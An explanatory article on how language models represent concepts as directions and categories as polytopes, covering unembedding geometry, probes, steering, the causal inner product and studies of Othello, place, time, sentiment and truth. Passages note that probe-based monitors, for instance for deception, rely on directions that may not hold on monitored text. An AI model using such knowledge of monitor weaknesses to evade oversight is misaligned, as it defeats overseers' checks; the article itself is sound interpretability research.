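# How large language models represent concepts as directions and polytopes, and what that means for interpretability and monitoring

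## What does it mean for a language model to represent a concept?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and computes its prediction from those lists. If a model can tell that a passage is in French, or that it mentions an animal, that information must be somewhere in the numbers. An influential account treats each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where many concepts seem to correspond to directions. The further a point lies along a direction, the stronger the concept is. Categories such as "mammal" seem to correspond to polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes with corners.

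Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, relies heavily on this picture. If deception has a direction, a very simple classifier could detect it while a model runs, and an engineer could steer the model away from it. How well such tools can work depends on how much of the picture is true, and to judge that we first need to know exactly what it means.

### From a sentence to a prediction

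Given the unfinished sentence "He is the", a language model first splits it into tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, processes these vectors. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, so the vector at "the" can come to include the information from "He" that the sentence is about a man. The layers between them process each token separately.

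At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays unless a later layer subtracts it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation vector is the list of numbers in the residual stream for one token at one layer.

After the last layer the model compares the activation vector at "the" with an unembedding vector for every token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. This gives each token a score, and a function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

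P(y) = exp(h · u(y)) / Σ exp(h · u(z))

Here h is the final activation vector, u(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, and the sum runs over all tokens z.

### A model small enough to draw

Suppose the vocabulary had four tokens and each vector had two entries. In this invented example, the first activation vector, (1, −1), represents the text "He is the".

| Token | Unembedding vector | Score, h = (1, −1) | Probability | Score, h = (1, 1) | Probability |
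|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (0, 0) | 0 | 4.2% | 0 | 0.6% |
| woman | (0, 2) | −2 | 0.6% | 2 | 4.2% |
| king | (3, 0) | 3 | 83.9% | 3 | 11.4% |
| queen | (3, 2) | 1 | 11.4% | 5 | 83.9% |

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use the same royal pair to show where a direction comes from. Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and the sum at the bottom of the softmax cancels. Take the logarithm, and what remains is

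log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king)).

In the toy model, the unembedding vector for "queen" minus the one for "king" is (0, 2), and its dot product with (1, −1) is −2. "Queen" is therefore e⁻², or about 0.135, times as likely as "king". Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "woman" also gives (0, 2), so "woman" is less likely than "man" by the same ratio. Since the same direction determines both ratios, it is reasonable to call it the concept direction for gender.

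The projection of h onto a direction is their dot product divided by the direction's length, here −2/2 = −1, and it measures how far h extends along that direction. Two directions are perpendicular when their dot product is zero. The step from "man" to "king" is (3, 0), which is perpendicular to (0, 2), so adding (0, 2) to the activation vector changes gender without changing royalty. As the right-hand columns of the table show, "queen" becomes about 7.4 times as likely as "king", while "king" remains about 20 times as likely as "man".

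In the toy example, the first coordinate is royalty and the second is gender, but real models rarely give each concept its own coordinate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates why with two features stored at right angles. Rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each coordinate respond to both, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. In a transformer, as Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a concept to align with a single coordinate of the residual stream, so researchers look for directions instead.

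The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, where no weight is negative and the weights add to one. For four pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The convex hull of a finite set of points is a polytope. In the toy model, the hull of the four unembedding vectors is a rectangle.

A simplex is the simplest polytope with a given number of corners, such as a triangle for three or a tetrahedron for four. If "mammal" is at (1, 0, 0), "bird" at (0, 1, 0) and "fish" at (0, 0, 1), their convex hull is a triangle. The point (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) is half mammal, a quarter bird and a quarter fish, and no other mixture of the corners gives that point. In the rectangle, different mixtures can give the same point. Its centre, (1.5, 1), is halfway between "king" and "woman" and also halfway between "queen" and "man". Two independent yes-or-no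 concepts produce a rectangle, whereas a simplex suits a single concept with several alternatives, none of which is a combination of the others.

In this literature, "polytope" can also mean a geometric arrangement of stored features, a region within which a network acts linearly, or, in monitoring, a safe region where activations are expected to stay.

### Probes, steering and AUROC

Researchers use this geometry for probing and steering. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and predicts a label for a concept, such as whether a statement is true. To build one, a researcher runs the model on texts with known labels, records the activation vectors at some layer, and fits the classifier to them. A linear probe computes one weighted sum, w · h + b, and usually passes it through a function that maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The weights w form a direction, and b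 sets the threshold. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of some vector to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. The move from (1, −1) to (1, 1) in the table is an example of steering.

Researchers usually evaluate a probe used as a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. If a probe assigns 0.9 and 0.6 to two deceptive texts, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to three honest ones, the deceptive text scores higher in five of the six deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even a high value doesn't show where to set the threshold for an alarm.

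### From word analogies to features as directions

The idea predates the transformer. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) examined the word vectors inside a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model. The network had no built-in knowledge of grammar or meaning, yet pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. For example, "apple" minus "apples" is close to "car" minus "cars", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is very near "queen". The researchers wrote 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "*see* is to *saw* as *return* is to what?". They answered each one by doing the arithmetic and picking the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one) to the result. Their largest vectors got 39.6% right, while guessing would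 get a small fraction of a percent.

Accuracy soon rose, but how much depended on the questions. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) introduced a new kind of word vector that scored 75% on a popular set of 19,544 analogies. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, trained their own GloVe vectors, which scored 80.4% on the popular set but 28.5% on a new set of 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. In the popular set, 57% of the questions about meaning were about countries and their capitals, which are easy. With another kind of word vector, Gladkova and colleagues scored up to 79% on capitals and 0% on animals and their shelters, such as "fox" and "den".

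The standard scoring also excludes the three words in the question as answers, so "queen" can be chosen even if the computed point lies closer to "king". A low score can occur even when the vectors contain the relation. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka showed in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* that a more sophisticated search could recover relations that the simple offset missed.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) reports a stricter version of the test, in which the question items also count as possible answers. In small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, the top-ranked answer was right 99.2% of the time. In ModernBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, replacing one subject with another shifted the vector in nearly the same direction whatever the sentence, with a cosine similarity of 0.89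 between the shifts. Both experiments used clean inputs with a fixed structure, so they show that constant offsets can still occur in modern networks under favourable conditions, but not how common they are in ordinary text.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, extended the idea from word vectors to whole networks. It proposed that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, and called this the linear representation hypothesis. If each feature i has direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … . "Linear" refers only to this sum. The network can use as much non-linear computation as it has available to work out from the text that a feature is present.

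The main reason to expect a network to represent features as directions is that a neuron in the next layer can then pick out a feature in a single step, since each neuron begins by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. With some other format, the network would need several layers to get the same information. This argument makes directions likely but does not rule out the alternatives.

The term "feature" is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, but then an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car" would qualify. They also considered counting only properties that people understand, but this would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network had learned to detect and no chemist had noticed. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted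 that this was slightly circular. Here, a concept is a property of text that people can name, such as "is true" or "is about an animal", while a feature is any property a model represents internally, named or not.

Whether a representation counts as linear depends on the choice of features. Zhang and McCoy give the example of the sequence 2, 1, 7. If the features are the three numbers, the sum of their vectors is the same as for 2, 7, 1, so the order is lost. If the features are pairs such as "7 in third place", the sum keeps the order, but every combination of content and position needs a separate feature. Zhang and McCoy propose building each pair systematically from a vector for the content and a vector for the position.

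### The strong and the weak form

The claim that networks represent features as directions has a strong form, that every feature a network uses is a direction, and a weak form, that some are. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, drew this distinction in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024).

If every feature is a direction, and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand, then a long enough list of directions completely describes the model, and people could check it for anything dangerous. If only some features are directions, the list may be accurate and still omit a dangerous feature.

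Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form speculative. He borrowed one of his arguments from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can know something without containing any item that stands for it. A chess program might move its knights correctly because many small circuits and rules of thumb together produce legal moves, without the rule for knights being stored anywhere. A search for a direction representing that rule would find nothing, even though the program follows it. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that he should have been bolder and used "is wrong" in the title. He also conceded that the uncontroversial evidence for the weak form may show only that more than zero things have directions, which doesn't establish much.

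The strong form can at least be refuted by a counterexample, and Lee and colleagues list several, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle. They object to the weak form, which says only that *some* features are directions and is what most researchers have in mind. No experiment can refute it, because if a feature turns out to have another shape, a defender can reply that it was never among the "some". By Lee and colleagues' count, the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" nonetheless appeared in 11 new papers in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

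Confirming results are also hard to combine into a general conclusion. Finding a direction for one feature is not evidence that another feature has one, and two studies of the "same" feature may be about different things. Lee and colleagues give the example of gender, which one research group tested by turning "king" into "queen" and another by looking at biased sentences about nurses. Models also change, so a result about one model may not hold for its successor.

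### What a testable claim looks like

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with many specific ones. Each must specify the model, the place in the model (usually a layer), the feature, and the data used to evaluate the claim. Whether the representation is linear can be answered only once all four are set.

Whether a representation looks linear can depend on which feature is tested. In a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear probes reached 99% accuracy when they sorted the pieces into "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. Probes that sorted the same pieces into black and white reached only 62 to 75%, which on its own would look like evidence against a linear representation. Their accuracy was low because the network stored the pieces relative to the player to move, not by color.

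The derivation with "king" and "queen" above applies to the final activation vector, the only one that the model multiplies directly with the unembedding vectors. But experiments tend to find the clearest directions, and the most effective steering, in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch as an open problem and object to papers that cite a theorem about the last layer to justify a probe on an earlier one.

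With the four items fixed, they separate two claims. One concerns decoding. Let h(x) be the activation vector for input x at the chosen layer and y(x) the correct label. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights W and offset b satisfy

E[ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε,

where ℓ is a measure of error, E is the average over the chosen data, and ε is the error one is prepared to tolerate. If ℓ counts 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise, the condition is simply that a linear probe reaches an accuracy of at least 1 − ε. Nothing in the definition says how large ε should be. An accuracy of 75% fails if the tolerance is 10% and passes if it is 30%, so a researcher who picks ε after seeing the result has tested very little.

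The other claim is that the model uses the feature. If a feature passes the first test, we can test this claim by changing the activation along the feature's direction and checking whether the output changes as it would if the feature itself had been different. Only this kind of intervention can show that the model relies on what the probe detects, however accurate the probe is.

The toy model shows how a concept can be decodable from an activation vector but unused at that point in the model. We can add a third entry to every activation vector, equal to 1 when the text comes from a newspaper and 0 when it does not, and add a third entry of 0 to every unembedding vector. A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) then identifies newspaper text without error. But the third entry contributes nothing to any token's score, so changing it does not affect the probabilities in the table.

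A failed linear probe is just as easy to over-interpret, because the information may be present in a form that a single weighted sum cannot extract. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes.

Steering along a direction that the model doesn't use has no effect. A monitor can rely on such a direction, provided that the direction still tracks the concept in the texts being monitored, which are rarely the ones in the researcher's dataset.

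## How does a concept become a direction, and what is the evidence?

In the toy model above, the step from "king" to "queen" equals the step from "man" to "woman" by construction. In a real model the two steps differ somewhat. Researchers also use the word "direction" for the step between two words, the weights of a probe, and the vector an engineer adds to steer the model. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how these are related. Their theory concerns the last layer, while most of the experimental evidence comes from earlier layers.

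### Difference vectors, probes and steering vectors

Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For gender, the pairs include "man" and "woman", "king" and "queen", and "actor" and "actress". Write γ(y) for the unembedding vector of token y, as they do, instead of the earlier u(y). Gender has a shared difference vector γ_W if every pair satisfies

γ(female word) − γ(male word) = α γ_W, with α > 0.

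The number α can vary from pair to pair. The step from "king" to "queen" may be longer than the step from "man" to "woman", but both must point in the same direction.

A shared difference vector is automatically a probe. The softmax cancellation that gave the log-odds of "queen" against "king" now gives, for any pair,

log [P(female word) / P(male word)] = α h · γ_W.

A researcher can therefore compute γ_W from the vocabulary, without running the model on any text, and use it to read gender from the final activation vector h. A fitted probe might also pick up accidental correlations. If French text were mostly about men, a gender probe could learn to respond to French, whereas γ_W would not.

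Steering requires more, because the steering vector λ_W should change its own concept without changing any concept that can vary independently of it. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can take any combination of values. Gender and English-versus-French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not, because the value of one restricts the value of the other. λ_W · γ_W must therefore be positive, and λ_W · γ_Z must be zero for every concept Z that is causally separable from W. These conditions do not require λ_W to equal γ_W.

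### Why a model's outputs do not fix its angles

In the toy model the two vectors happen to coincide, because (0, 2) is both the step from "man" to "woman" and a vector that steers gender alone. Suppose we replace every unembedding vector (a, b) with (a + b, b), and every activation vector (p, q) with (p, q − p). The new dot product is (a + b)p + b(q − p) = ap + bq, the same as before, so every token's score and probability are unchanged. But the step from "man" to "woman" is now (2, 2), while the step from "man" to "king" is still (3, 0), so the angle between gender and royalty has changed from 90 degrees to 45.

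The steering vector no longer matches the difference vector either. Adding the difference vector, (2, 2), to an activation vector in the new coordinates would raise "queen" relative to "king" by 8, but it would also raise "king" relative to "man" by 6. The steering vector that changes only gender is (0, 2).

The same trick works for any invertible matrix A and any constant vector β. Replacing γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β and h with A^(−T)h, where A^(−T) is the inverse transpose of A, leaves all output probabilities unchanged. The constant β adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels in the softmax. Training depends on the final vectors only through those probabilities, so there is no obvious reason why the ordinary dot product between two concept directions should mean anything.

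However, parallel steps stay parallel under any such change, so the existence of a shared difference vector does not depend on the coordinates. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, also reports a 2024 theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

### The causal inner product and whitening

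An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. The dot product is one example, and others have the form vᵀMw for a suitable matrix M. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one under which any two causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They prove that it turns difference vectors into steering vectors:

λ_W = M γ_W.

Mγ_W meets both conditions for a steering vector. Its product with γ_W is positive because it equals the squared length of γ_W under the new rule. Its product with γ_Z is zero for every causally separable Z because the rule is defined to make it zero. Since γ_W was already the probe direction, the matrix M connects all three notions.

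A concept's steering vector is unique only if the concept and others causally separable from it together span the whole space. In LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 4,096-dimensional vectors, each concept would need 4,095 others, but Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in total.

Park and colleagues could not find M by listing thousands of concepts, so they made an assumption about the vocabulary. If a word is drawn from it at random, learning that the word is French should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This could easily be false in ordinary text, where word frequencies matter. The assumption narrows M down but leaves one free number per dimension. They had no principle for choosing those numbers and took the simplest option, M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which describes how much they vary in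 each direction across the vocabulary.

The same choice amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

E[γ] is the average unembedding vector. After this step, the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions, and the ordinary dot product between their differences is the causal inner product. Multiplying the activation vectors by Cov(γ)^(1/2) keeps the output probabilities unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same kind of centred, shared space.

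In the toy model, whitening turns the 3-by-2 rectangle into a square with corners at (±1, ±1). It also turns the slanted version into a square of the same size, restoring the right angle. For the slanted version, Cov(γ)⁻¹(2, 2) gives (0, 2), the vector that steers gender alone. This works because the four-word vocabulary contains every combination of gender and royalty exactly once. Whether it works in a real vocabulary is an empirical question, and one objection is that whitening makes nearly all vectors perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, whatever they represent.

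### The experiments on LLaMA-2

Most of the 27 concepts came from a set of analogies by Gladkova and colleagues. Park and colleagues added others, such as translation between languages. They could use only words that are single tokens in LLaMA-2's vocabulary, which excluded words such as "princess". This left 63 pairs for singular and plural nouns, 11 for gender and 4 for pronouns and their possessives.

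For each pair, they averaged the difference vectors of all the other pairs for the same concept and measured how far the held-out pair's difference vector extended along that average. They did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs aligned with the average much better than the random pairs did. The exception, which shows that the test could fail, was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats", perhaps because a bus relates to its seats differently from how most things relate to their parts.

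Most concept directions were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, apart from clusters of related ones such as verb forms and language pairs. To the researchers' surprise, the ordinary dot product gave fairly similar results in LLaMA-2. The clearest difference was in the direction for common versus rare words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts under the ordinary dot product but much less under the causal one. In Gemma-2B, a Google model, the ordinary dot product did not capture the semantic structure at all, while the causal one still did. The evidence for whitening therefore comes more from Gemma-2B than from LLaMA-2, the model in the main experiments.

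The French-to-Spanish direction, computed from word pairs alone, also separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. To test steering, the researchers used ChatGPT to generate contexts that LLaMA-2 would complete with "king", such as "Long live the", and added increasing multiples of Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W for gender to the final activation vectors. "Queen" became more likely relative to "king", but capitalised "King" did not. At the two largest strengths, "king" was no longer among the five most likely tokens. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word became "woman", which fits the gender concept, but the expected counterpart, "queen", came second.

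### Which representations count as the same?

Park and colleagues chose one inner product and explained why. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that most studies make a similar choice without mentioning it. In their view, the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which changes to a representation count as just another way of describing it.

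If any invertible linear change of coordinates counts as redescription, a researcher can still claim that pairs of activations differ by a constant vector, or that a concept occupies a two-dimensional plane, but not that two concepts are perpendicular. Angles become meaningful if only rotations, shifts and uniform rescaling count. Lengths, such as the strength of a steering vector, are meaningful only if uniform rescaling is also ruled out. Yao and colleagues point out that the hypothesis that concepts are directions usually needs no inner product, but that the evidence for it often consists of cosine similarities, which require one.

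Their argument matters most when researchers mix probes and steering. If a change of coordinates turns each activation vector h into Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, but probe weights w must become A^(−T)w to give the same readings. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, and researchers sometimes compare them by cosine similarity or add the probe weights to the activations. Either step assumes a particular inner product.

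Sometimes the architecture determines which changes to a model's vectors merely redescribe the same computation. An attention head compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by dot product, so transforming all of its queries by an invertible matrix, and its keys by the inverse transpose, does not change what the model computes. This transformation can change the angles between keys, so those angles are not a property of the computation. It does not affect the residual stream, so it does not rule out claims about angles there.

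One could reply that a trained model has one specific set of weights, so its angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that generalising requires showing that the angles recur across training runs. The reply seems good enough for someone monitoring a single deployed model, but much less so for a paper on how language models in general represent truth.

### How researchers find a direction

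In the middle layers there are no unembedding vectors to subtract. Instead, a researcher collects activation vectors for texts with and without the concept. The simplest method is the difference of means,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activation vectors of the positive and negative examples. Logistic regression instead fits the weights and offset of a linear probe so that it assigns high probability to the correct labels.

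The difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions even on clean data, as Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark explain in a paper on truth discussed below. Suppose that truth shifts the activation vector by (2, 0), and that the topic shifts it by (z, z), where z varies independently of truth. The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the effect of truth. But a classifier separates true statements from false ones better with weights (1, −1), because the topic then contributes z − z = 0. Logistic regression moves towards those weights, which are 45 degrees away from the direction of truth's effect.

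Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method from 1936, makes this correction explicitly. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix within the two classes:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

With unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes, logistic regression finds the same direction. The formula resembles the one for λ_W, which uses an inverse covariance matrix to turn a probe, the difference between unembedding vectors at the last layer, into a steering vector. Here, an inverse covariance matrix turns a candidate steering vector, the difference between activation vectors in a middle layer, into a probe.

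The choice of method matters more in some cases than in others. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) compared five methods for finding a sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The directions from difference of means and logistic regression had a cosine similarity of 0.99. The lowest similarity between directions from any two methods was 0.73, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.03 with any of them.

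### The Othello board

The best-known early test of linear representation comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which trained a small transformer to produce legal moves in the board game Othello. The training data consisted only of lists of moves, with no text and no information about the board. Non-linear probes could recover the position of the pieces from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly, which looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

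*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same eight-layer model but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". It tested the probes on 1,000 new games. Layers are numbered from 0, and the figures are the percentages of squares the probes classified correctly.

| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
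|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

Always guessing the most likely state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy. The labels make such a difference because the players alternate, so a black piece is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. A single weighted sum cannot reverse its sign according to whose turn it is, although a non-linear probe can.

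To check that the model used these directions, Nanda and colleagues added them to the residual stream at every layer to flip a piece, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10. Erasing a piece worked even better, with an average of 0.02 errors. But towards the end of a game, the model often found the correct legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the full board, so it probably has other ways of finding moves.

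### Places and dates

Latitude and time vary continuously, unlike an Othello square, which has only three states. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines through LLaMA-2, recorded the activation vector at the end of each name, and fitted a linear regression to predict coordinates or dates. They report R², the share of the variation that the regression accounts for, on names not used to fit it.

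In the 70-billion-parameter model, at 60% of its depth, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for the year in which a historical figure died and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, it was only 0.36. Non-linear probes did not raise any of these scores by more than 0.02.

A probe can reach a high R² even if the model contains no map. The model might have a separate direction for each country, and the geography would come from the probe if it multiplied each direction by that country's latitude. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time during training. The average error for places in the missing country rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The probe tended to put the country in the right direction relative to others, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark considered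 this weak evidence for real spatial features and could not rule out a hierarchy of regions.

There was also some evidence that the 7-billion-parameter model uses this information, because fixing the value of one neuron that tracked release dates changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. More recently, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used several features to fit a curved shape to release dates in the same model, which suggests that one straight axis for time was a simplification.

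### Sentiment

Tigges and colleagues derived a direction that runs from negative to positive sentiment from 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives placed in a film review template. The same direction also separated positive words from negative ones in ordinary web text and in a French translation of *Harry Potter*.

In a harder test, the researchers took real film reviews that Pythia-2.8B, an open model, classified correctly, and removed the component along the sentiment direction from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas still lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the model had been collecting the sentiment of a clause at the punctuation after it.

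The method of finding the direction mattered more here than the high cosine similarities would suggest. Tigges and colleagues swapped the sentiment component between pairs of positive and negative phrases in Pythia-1.4B. The prediction flipped in 53.5% of cases with a direction they had optimised for its effect on the output, compared with 17.4% for difference of means and 16.8% for logistic regression. They acknowledge that optimising for an effect can overfit or push activations into unusual regions, and they suspect that their single direction might split into several more specific ones.

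### True and false statements

The most interesting of these early results for monitoring concerned truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with versions containing "not". Because the statements were simple, the model was likely to have learned the relevant facts.

The researchers first had to find where the model represents truth. They took a prompt with a false statement about Chicago and replaced one activation vector at a time with the corresponding vector from a prompt with a true statement about Toronto. Apart from the vectors at the city's name and the very end of the prompt, only those at the end of the statement, including its full stop, affected the answer. In LLaMA-2-13B, the researchers then used vectors from layer 15 of 40.

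True and false statements separated clearly within each dataset, but the direction sometimes differed between datasets. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model but in the same direction in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent more abstract concepts. In both models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly.

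The truth probes had to detect something other than how likely the text was, since probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tended to be false. For example, the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Across the negated Spanish statements, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89.

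Marks and Tegmark then shifted the model's activations for Spanish statements along each direction and measured how much its answers changed. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones, or the reverse.

| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
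| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The probes were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13B model the difference-of-means direction shifted the model's answer far more than the logistic regression direction did. We would expect this if logistic regression had found weights that were good for detecting truth but poor for changing the answer, as in the invented example. In the 70B model the gap was smaller and sometimes reversed.

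The last row complicates the interpretation because a direction for likely text, which is a poor truth probe, still changed the answers a lot. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happens because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated (0.95) for Spanish statements without negation, but they list the result among their open questions. They also could not separate truth from being uncontroversial or commonly believed. Whether such probes work on very different text is a separate question.

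### The theory covers the last layer, the evidence the middle

The causal inner product comes from the unembedding vectors, so it applies to the last layer. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a reason to expect linear structure there. According to Lee and colleagues, its analysis shows that the softmax and the usual training objective promote this structure. The analysis is also limited to that layer.

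Yet the sentiment directions generalised best to real reviews near the middle of the model, and the probes for place and time stopped improving about halfway through. In the Othello model, accuracy reached 99% in layer 4 and stayed at that level in later layers. Lee and colleagues cite a broader study of six properties, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, in which probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. They also note that researchers have found *non-linear* representations most often in the last layer.

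Newer work shows that the middle layers' advantage extends beyond these concepts. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tested three models on a standard collection of text-embedding tasks. Some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task, with average improvements of 2 to 16%, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. *Where meaning lives* (2026) also found that the last layer was rarely the best place for linear probes of psycholinguistic features.

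One likely reason the last layer is worse is that it has the narrower job of scoring the next token. In the truth experiment, the activations nearest the output already encoded the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", while the statement itself was represented further from the output. This would not explain why the middle layers are linear.

Some researchers are trying to extend the theory backwards. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) develops methods for probing and steering at the last layer and leaves the intermediate ones to future work. *FishBack* (2026) begins with a matrix G that measures how strongly a small change in the final activation vector affects the output probabilities, and carries it back one layer at a time:

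G(layer ℓ) = Aᵀ G(layer ℓ + 1) A.

A is the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes at layer ℓ affect layer ℓ + 1. Applying the formula repeatedly gives every layer its own way of measuring lengths and angles, based on effects on the output. But these derivatives depend on the text being processed, so the same concept direction can have a different length in every sentence, and small distortions multiply from layer to layer. The matrix measures sensitivity, and nothing in its definition makes causally separable concepts perpendicular, so the middle layers do not yet have an equivalent of the last layer's causal inner product.

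## How do categories and hierarchies become polytopes?

Word pairs such as "king" and "queen" define a direction for gender because the two words differ in little else. "Is an animal" has no difference vectors to compare, because no word matches "dog" in every respect except being an animal. A choice between mammal, bird, fish and reptile is harder still, because it has four options instead of two. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory of the causal inner product to such concepts. It concludes that a category is a polytope, and that a general concept is perpendicular to the distinctions within it.

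Like the earlier theory, the extension concerns the last layer and uses the whitened token vectors g(y). Each concept has a set of tokens. The set for "mammal" includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One concept is subordinate to another if its tokens are a subset of the other's. Every mammal word is also an animal word, so "mammal" is subordinate to "animal".

### From a direction to a vector

The earlier rule for steering vectors requires them to leave a concept unchanged only if it can vary independently of the target concept. Being a mammal is not independent of being an animal, so a vector that made "dog" much more likely and "eagle" only slightly more likely could still count as an animal vector, even though it favors mammals over birds. Park and colleagues therefore require the vector to leave subordinate concepts unchanged too. Steering towards "animal" should make animals more likely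 relative to plants and furniture, without changing the odds of mammal against bird, or of "dog" against "cat".

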